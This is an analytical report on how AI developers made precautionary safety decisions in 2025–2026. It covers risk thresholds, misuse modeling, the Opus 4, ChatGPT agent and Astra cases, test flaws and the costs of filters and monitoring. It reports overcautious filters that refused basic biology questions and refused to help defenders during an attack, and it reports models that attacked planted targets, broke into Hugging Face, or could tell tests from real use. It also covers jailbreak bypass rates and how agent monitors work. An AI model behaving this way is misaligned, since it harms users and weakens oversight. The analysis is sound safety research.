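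The 25-point line limits how much a model can raise an attempt's chance of success, so the yearly risk it permits depends on how many people try. If 100 grories each had a 1% chance of trying in a given year, a rise of 25 points would add 0.25 successful attacks a year, or one every four years. That is 2,500 times the limit in the example above. Raman and colleagues intended the line to be conservative, but it would be far too high if these inputs were anywhere near correct.

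They would also treat a model as an intolerable deception risk if it could tell whether it was in a test or in real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, unless there was strong evidence that it shared its developers' aims. They have low confidence in the 60% figure, partly because a deceptive model might deliberately answer at random.

To turn test results into yearly risk, a developer needs a model of the whole path to harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti, builds one from historical cases, expert estimates and forecasts based on similar events. It estimates, for example, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The model accounts for how often people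 with the ability would try to use it, which the 25-point line leaves out.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt so far in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a success. They estimated how these factors would change as AI models solved harder problems on two cybersecurity tests. By their estimates, AI at its October 2025 level raised the expected damage from seven kinds of attack, most of all from phishing by amateurs. It lowered the expected damage from the other two, partly because the researchers assumed that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers.

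Most of these estimates came from language models playing the role of experts. For one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, the researchers also asked nine human experts. The language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these gaps. If three factors were each 70% too low, their product would be less than 3% of the correct figure. In practice, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the language models'.

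Because of this uncertainty, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They hope publishing the numbers will help experts see exactly where they disagree.

A company can still learn something by running such a model with several plausible sets of numbers. In Larch's case, with a limit of 0.0001, safeguards that remove 99.9% of the added risk would meet the limit whether each group's chance of trying was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Safeguards that remove 90% would meet it only at 0.1%, and doubling the limit to 0.0002 would not change that. If the company could show no more than 90%, it would have to improve its safeguards or find good evidence that attacks are rarely attempted.

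## What happened when developers acted before they were sure?

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions on four occasions without proof that a model was dangerous. Two concerned biological weapons and one concerned cyberattacks. In the fourth, Anthropic announced three restrictions together, including one on a model it hadn't begun to train.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under its ordinary protections. Tests placed the model well below the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to put stronger protections on its next flagship model, even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted them ready in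 time and expected to find faults it would have to fix.

The next top model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some weapons-related tests. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found its behavior more worrying, and some outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, improved only modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

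None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The tests covered tasks related to weapons, not the making of a weapon, and Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to the threshold. But under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stronger set of protections. The main addition was a group of language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which it describes as techniques that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field despite the safeguards. It paid outsiders to look for them. To make the model's weights harder to steal, it also limited how fast data could leave its systems and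 required a second person to authorize sensitive actions.

The protections had gaps. The filters at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered three other kinds. Outside testers also found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had found remedies for them.

Because the company had started early, it could switch on the protections the day it released the model. It also said it might return to its ordinary protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need the stronger ones.

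*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not publicly defined the next level, ASL-4, despite promising in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic still said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

The objection is stronger against Anthropic's readiness than against its tests. The company's policy described the abilities that would require ASL-4, so testers could look for them. But if testers had found those abilities, the company would have had no published plan for what to do next.

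### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the agent as High for biology without direct proof that it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI believes one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory skill, which written tests can measure only indirectly.

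OpenAI had prepared for the decision. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It released the agent the following month.

Fourteen months later, OpenAI was still using the High rating for biology as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the scores of a much newer model, Astra, with thresholds based on the performance of human experts:

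| Written test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice (60 questions) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (156 questions) | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds if refusals count as correct answers, but only two if they don't. OpenAI counts them as correct because a model that declines a question may still know the answer, and someone might get it by bypassing the refusal. This is a sensible way to find an upper limit on what a model knows, but it can make a model trained to refuse more often look more dangerous. OpenAI attributes much of the jump in some of Astra's scores to its safety training.

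OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests are now too easy to be informative and is considering dropping them. It says that studies in real laboratories could still change the rating. When OpenAI wrote this, researchers had already published a large study of this kind, on models from the summer of 2025.

### A trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory.

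Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants were given no instructions beyond safety training and the goal of each task, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

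Participants in the trial could use Claude Opus 4 without safety filters, so the results are directly relevant to Anthropic's decision. They could also use several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. Hong and colleagues do not name ChatGPT agent among them, so the trial is weaker evidence about OpenAI's decision.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Language models made no detectable difference on this measure. Four of the 77 people with them completed the tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

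The group with language models did better on some smaller measures. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with language models and 63% without, which was a statistically significant difference. People with language models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of them reached the step.

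Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The models were good at explaining how to grow cells but often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because they could watch someone do the work. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

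Language models helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A company that relied only on such tests would therefore tend to overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory.

### Were the biology precautions false alarms?

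The trial makes it more likely that Anthropic's precaution was a false alarm, but it was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the main sequence. The actual rates were near 6%, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

Suppose someone thought before the trial that there was a 50% chance the models had no effect and a 50% chance they raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It would therefore find no significant difference 64% of the time if the effect were real, and about 95% of the time if there were no effect. Such a finding should lower the probability of a real effect only from 50% to about 40%.

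The trial would have had a 73% chance of detecting a larger effect, a rise to about 17%, and the same result should lower the probability that an effect of that size is real from 50% to about 22%. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect.

Whether the alarm was false also depends on how much help counts as dangerous. The data are consistent with language models having any effect on the success rate from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. Even a 7-point rise is well below the 25-point increase that Raman and colleagues proposed as an intolerable risk, so the models were safe by their standard.

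The conclusion changes under a stricter limit. In the earlier example of 100 hostile groups, an attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time without help. If the 1.4-fold estimate for a typical task carried over to a whole attack, the success rate would rise to 0.14%. That would add 0.0004 successful attacks a year, four times the limit in the example. Anthropic's threshold was "significant" help, with no number given, so we can't tell from it which comparison is right.

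Real attackers would also differ from the participants. They might work in a group, take years and learn to get much more out of a model than people who had four hours of training in using one. But they would have to acquire materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial provided, and combine the separate tasks into one process. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

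A decision based on a false alarm can still be reasonable. In May 2025, Anthropic had worrying results from written tests and experts, and no large laboratory trial to weigh against them. It chose filters that restrict a narrow range of uses instead of withholding the model. A company can justify such a mild response even when danger is fairly unlikely. If later laboratory studies also find little effect, as this trial did, the case for keeping the same precautions indefinitely will be much weaker.

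However, developers may release new models before later studies are finished. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the eight weeks were over, and Hong and colleagues published their results the following February. By the time a developer can clear one model based on a laboratory trial, it may need results for a more capable one.

### Astra, August and September 2026

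The third case took much less time. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model with Critical capability can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

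The tests were still preliminary, so OpenAI did not know whether Astra met the definition, but it paused all internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and asked government agencies and outside safety groups to test it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

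OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks, but the Astra rating doesn't fully explain the pause. OpenAI later wrote that it followed the July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On August 18, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

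OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that many other projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were also still paused. OpenAI restarted the training run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating and announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

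The most impressive evidence for the rating came from two long experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. In one experiment, Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and after 29 hours had combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the public version's defenses. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In the other experiment, Astra took less than 12 hours to give an ordinary user's account full control of an operating system.

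Other results were less conclusive. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one that it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

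An outside company, Irregular, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's results do not clearly meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's own experts showed success against one browser and one operating system. They let Astra run up to 64 helper agents, a difference in setup that may explain why they got further than Irregular. On a strict reading of the definition, the published evidence more firmly supports the claim that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical capability than the claim that Astra "meets" the definition. OpenAI may have treated Astra as Critical partly out of caution, even after confirming the rating.

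OpenAI argued that it needed the safeguards to prevent both attacks by people who misuse Astra and attacks that Astra starts without permission.

To prevent misuse, the developer trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added filters that can interrupt an answer, and made the model refuse more when an account looked suspicious. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and planned to open them to more defenders later. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw was real, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%.

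Training the model to refuse would not have been enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. At Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on the filters and account checks catching people who keep trying.

To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard or impossible tasks and planted fake targets nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's actions when customers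 use it with tools. The monitor runs alongside the model, so it may stop a harmful action only after the action has begun.

On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Most of the card's evidence also compares Astra with Sol. This can show that Astra is less likely to misbehave or obey an attacker, but Astra can do far more damage when it does either. To show that the overall risk was acceptable, OpenAI would have had to weigh Astra's better safeguards against its greater ability and say how much risk it would accept.

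One clear benefit of acting early was that OpenAI did not have to halt development while it worked out the safeguards. It started on them while the rating was still uncertain, so it could confirm the rating and declare the safeguards sufficient on the same day.

### Anthropic's three restrictions, November 2026

In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed delays there too. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a pause in releasing models, a limit on using one model inside the company and a delay in training another. Some press coverage did not distinguish between these three measures.

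Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because it found that its misuse filters did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the pause would last until the company could improve the filters, but Amodei gave no date. Anthropic's doubt was about the safeguards, so better filters could end the pause even if the models stayed just as capable.

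**Internal use.** Anthropic also limited how its own staff could use one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. It imposed the limit before it had a final test result. A filter on the public product would not reduce the risks of internal use.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before starting. He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

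Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described the third step correctly. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, opened with the first. But Nolan's (2026) headline was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Johnson's opening paragraphs linked the six weeks to a public release.

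The six-week delay applied to a model that did not yet exist, and the pause in releases had no fixed end. Someone who read only those accounts might conclude that Anthropic had finished a model and would release it in January. The distinction matters for judging the precautions, because both keep a model from customers, but a training delay also prevents theft of the model's weights, since they don't exist yet.

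It is too early to say whether any of the three steps was necessary, and it may never be clear whether the training delay was. Anthropic had no test results for a model it hadn't trained, and it did not call that model dangerous. It delayed training because its security and alignment methods fell short of its own standard, a shortfall it could check directly. The delay will therefore not have been a false alarm about the model, even if the finished model turns out to be harmless.

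### How reliable are the tests?

In all these cases, the companies had to rely on tests with known flaws, some of which overstate a model's abilities and some of which understate them. Written biology questions can make a model look more useful to a novice than it is in a laboratory. Tests that use familiar software vulnerabilities can make it look better at finding attacks than it is. Refusals can hide what it can do, and testers may give it too little time or too few tools to show its full ability.

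Sometimes the test software is flawed. OpenAI retired a biology test in which a model had to pick which of five proteins would attach to a target. The instructions didn't reveal that only one would, but early versions of a model worked this out from a software label containing "single_true". In a cybersecurity test, the public grading program could not always identify which flaw a model had found, so OpenAI had to write a better program.

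A single score can also misrepresent progress. On the retired protein test, Astra scored 0% and the less capable Sol scored 7.6%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, recorded its highest score yet on one virology test with Astra. Astra scored about the same as Sol on a second biology test and worse on a third. A company that used only one of these tests could conclude that the danger had grown, stayed the same or shrunk, depending on the test.

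Companies can reduce such errors by combining different kinds of evidence, as OpenAI did for Astra's cyber rating. A successful break-in to a real browser is more convincing than a high score on known flaws, because it is hard to fake and attackers would face the same software. Biology has no equally quick and safe test. The closest is a trial with harmless materials, which takes months and still leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do.

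### Counting the errors

Four cases are far too few to estimate how often precautionary decisions are wrong. By OpenAI's account, the alarm about Astra was real. If both biology alarms were false, which the evidence doesn't establish, one alarm in three would have been real, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1% to 91%. Even that range assumes that the cases are independent and typical, but two of them concerned the same danger in the same summer, and both companies judged models with similar kinds of tests.

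These cases also can't show how often companies miss a danger, because the company took precautions in every one. To estimate that, researchers would need to check whether any models that companies had cleared, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were dangerous. Medicine has the same problem when only patients who test positive get a second, more accurate test. Doctors then learn about some of the false alarms but never find the patients whom the first test missed.

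The absence of a disaster is weak evidence about whether Opus 4 needed its filters. Nothing would have happened if the model was harmless, or if it was dangerous and the filters worked. Even a dangerous model without filters could go years without contributing to an attack.

Researchers could learn more by running the same laboratory trial on several models, some that companies had flagged and some they had cleared, without telling the assessors which was which. If the flagged models gave novices no more help than the cleared ones, the written tests would be poor grounds for a precaution. If a cleared model gave substantial help, the company would have missed a risk. Each comparison would need hundreds of people if success rates were as low as in the 2025 trial. It would also have to finish before the next generation of models arrived to affect a decision about release.

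## What does a stricter threshold cost users and the company?

A stricter threshold has four main drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate requests, monitoring uses computing power, customers wait longer for new models, and research inside the company slows down. Developers have published fairly good figures for filters and monitoring, but very few for lost sales or lost research.

### Blocked requests

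When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set a filter to send almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Silicon Canals reported that testers at The Verge and Business Insider triggered the filter with the question "What are mitochondria" and with others about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that the filter was triggered almost as soon as a new coding session began.

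Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that building a more precise filter before release would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists therefore faced restrictions so that everyone else could use the model sooner. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter on rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and in its tests the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology questions. Users could then ask Fable about symptoms and lab results, but the filter still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic accepted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

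Those scientists may be missing a lot. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable, with lighter safeguards for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, nearly half of the proteins Mythos designed attached to their targets in laboratory tests, an early step in developing many drugs. The usual rate is 10–15%. A laboratory that needs ten working proteins would have to test about 20 of Mythos's designs, compared with 67 to 100 at the usual rate. The real loss is probably smaller, because blocked scientists can still use a weaker Claude model, which may do better than the usual rate.

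Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate security work, and even long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, users may be able to review a flagged action and continue. In software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it wanted in the long run, but its announcement didn't estimate how often it would occur.

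When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but they refused to help. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-source model instead. A refusal during an attack does far more harm than one that interrupts a student's homework, so the number of refusals is only a rough measure of the harm they do.

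A developer can't tune a filter to stop every attacker without also blocking some defenders, because the two often ask for the same thing. OpenAI acknowledges that no system can completely prevent cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

### How often do filters refuse?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which cover its Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), measured this on 5,000 real conversations, so the increase was about 19 refusals.

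Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an earlier design with three newer ones:

| Filter design | Share of real queries refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks questions and answers separately | 0.073% | 100 | 19 |
| One filter that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 | 9 |
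| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 28 | 9 |
| Final design, which also reads the model's internal activity | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5 |

The final design beats the earlier one in every column, which a company could not achieve just by changing how strict a filter is. But it refuses more queries than the design above it in the table. The last column is uncertain because attackers found only one serious weakness in the final design.

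Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 0.38% is a share of conversations and 0.05% is a share of queries. Compared with the earlier design in the table, the drop is about a third.

If a model refuses 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, the refusals fall on a small group of users, because most people never ask about pathogens or toxins. If 1% of queries concerned biology and all the refusals were among them, the model would refuse one in 20 biology queries. Users would learn much more from refusal rates broken down by profession than from an average alone.

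A falling refusal rate can also mean that the company has relaxed its rules. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters interrupt an average coding session about 60% less often with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, partly because Anthropic now lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The change may well be sensible, but the 60% figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from a more accurate filter.

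Anthropic's test results are another way to measure how much safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Since they are the same model, the gap of about 5 points probably comes mostly from their different safeguards. Fable 5 scored 42%, so someone upgrading to Fable 5.1 would still have gained about 14 points, much more than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

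Safeguards can also reduce privacy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that everyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic has since worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps this data in the customer's own cloud storage. Filters also made independent testing harder. When a filter sent a coding task to the weaker model, the coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

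### Computing power

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring takes about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference is running a model, as opposed to training it. The monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools, and all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's 20% figure is the computing that safety monitoring adds relative to the work being monitored, not to all of the company's computing. If the monitored work made up a quarter of the total, monitoring would add about 5% to OpenAI's overall use. The added computing varies a lot between tasks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, so it is not an estimate of how much more customers will pay.

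Filters for weapons-related questions are now much cheaper to run. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, and the newest add about 1%. The saving comes mainly from checking in two stages. First, a very cheap detector reuses calculations the model has already made. It then passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a more expensive filter.

OpenAI's monitoring also works in stages, but it is harder to do because it has to follow an agent's actions and reasoning through a long task and look for data theft, unauthorized access and attempts to defeat safeguards. The history of Anthropic's filters suggests that engineers may be able to make this monitoring cheaper too, but more capable models may need closer monitoring, which would offset some of the savings.

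### Later releases

Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He gives no total, but a rough estimate is possible for a six-week delay. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calculates that a $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in July. That implies revenue of about $65 billion a year, or $7.5 billion in six weeks.

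Anthropic would lose only part of this by delaying a model, because customers would keep paying for its existing ones. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $750 million. The 10% is invented, and the loss could be much larger if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there. Anthropic could afford either loss. It had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus for investors.

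Withdrawing a model after release may be worse for business than delaying its release, because customers have already built products and routines around the model. In June 2026, a US government order took Fable and Mythos offline. Fortune (2026) reported concerns that such orders could cost a developer billions in revenue and drive foreign customers elsewhere. A delay may therefore save the company money if it makes a forced withdrawal less likely.

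Users also lose whatever the model would have done for them during the delay. They lose little by waiting six weeks for some uses, such as writing a report. For cyber defense, a model's value depends on whether defenders get it before attackers do. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that competitors might release models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months without similar safety measures, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. If attackers get such a model in six months, a three-month delay for defenders would halve the time they have to find and fix flaws first.

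### Slower research

Restrictions inside a company affect its researchers before any customer. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers if the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each project before letting it resume. OpenAI said the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

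False alarms now interrupt research too. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research staff. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company moved safety and alignment projects to its more secure systems first, so that those projects would lose less time.

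In recent months Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and by late November it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, Nolan reported. Anthropic pays them the same salaries but loses the work they would otherwise have done on new models. Their new work may make up for some of that loss by improving filters, which would allow earlier releases.

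*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, used by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group thinks the figure is a slight underestimate.

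Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep developing better methods during the six weeks and use them when training begins. The delay could therefore slow Anthropic's scientific progress only a little, even if customers had to wait the full six weeks for the finished model.

Lifland expects more from another measure in Amodei's essay, a waiting period before the company uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying 14 days. If it kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the group's model predicts that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the predicted delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All these figures are medians from wide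 ranges. Those for the longer waiting period also generously assume that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

The 2 to 3 days measure only the benefit of slowing training, which gives people more time before a dangerous model exists. Pausing a release has a separate benefit, because it keeps a finished model away from people who would misuse it. If Anthropic holds a finished model back for six weeks, the public can't misuse it during that time, even if the pause doesn't slow research.

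### Does caution always cost money?

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on November 30, the day Amodei announced the training delay. The rise may suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to seriously damage the company, but it is only weak evidence that they approved of it.

The delay's effect on Anthropic's stock price is hard to isolate because several things happened at once. Over the preceding weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Amodei's statement that no incident had caused the delay may have reassured investors. His essay also proposed new laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors. The stock had also begun trading only that month, so nobody knew how much it moved on an ordinary day.

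The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. Even at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's last private funding round, 7% is about $68 billion, roughly 90 times the $750 million in the earlier estimate, so investors were probably reacting to more than six weeks of sales. Learning more would require comparing the stock with similar companies over several days, and doing so for many safety announcements. Even then, the comparison would measure only how investors expected the company's value to change, not how much users lost because of the delay.

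The limited release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 is somewhat better evidence that caution can benefit a company. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners because it could find software flaws. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence, told Fortune (2026) that this was good for Anthropic's brand, and the program also brought the company closer to some of the largest technology firms. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with filters. It still topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web.

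This strategy probably works best for a company that is already ahead. Large customers accepted Anthropic's conditions because no competitor offered anything as good. A company in third place might lose its customers to competitors.

Amodei also argues that a reputation for responsibility attracts staff. He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rival employers became more interested in the practice once candidates gave it as their reason. He has an interest in saying this, though companies could at least check recruits' choices.

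A missed danger can also be expensive. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Precautions that prevent such an incident also protect shareholders.

However, companies believe that customers dislike strict safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how Anthropic was trying to reduce some of its original restrictions on Mythos and Fable as it prepared to go public. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it presented lower prices, better privacy and more precise filters as answers to customers' complaints. Caution may improve a company's reputation, but the company still loses sales when filters stop paying customers.

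### Restricted and staged release

A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by giving people different levels of access. It might use a **staged release**, starting with trusted defenders and adding more groups over time. It might also sell a weaker version to the public or exempt vetted users from some filters.

Anthropic has used all of these methods. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the first Mythos partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which could use the model to look for flaws in their own products. The program, Project Glasswing, began with roughly 50 partners and had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities by June. Anthropic then added about 150 organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing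 as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* reported that the expansion also reached more countries.

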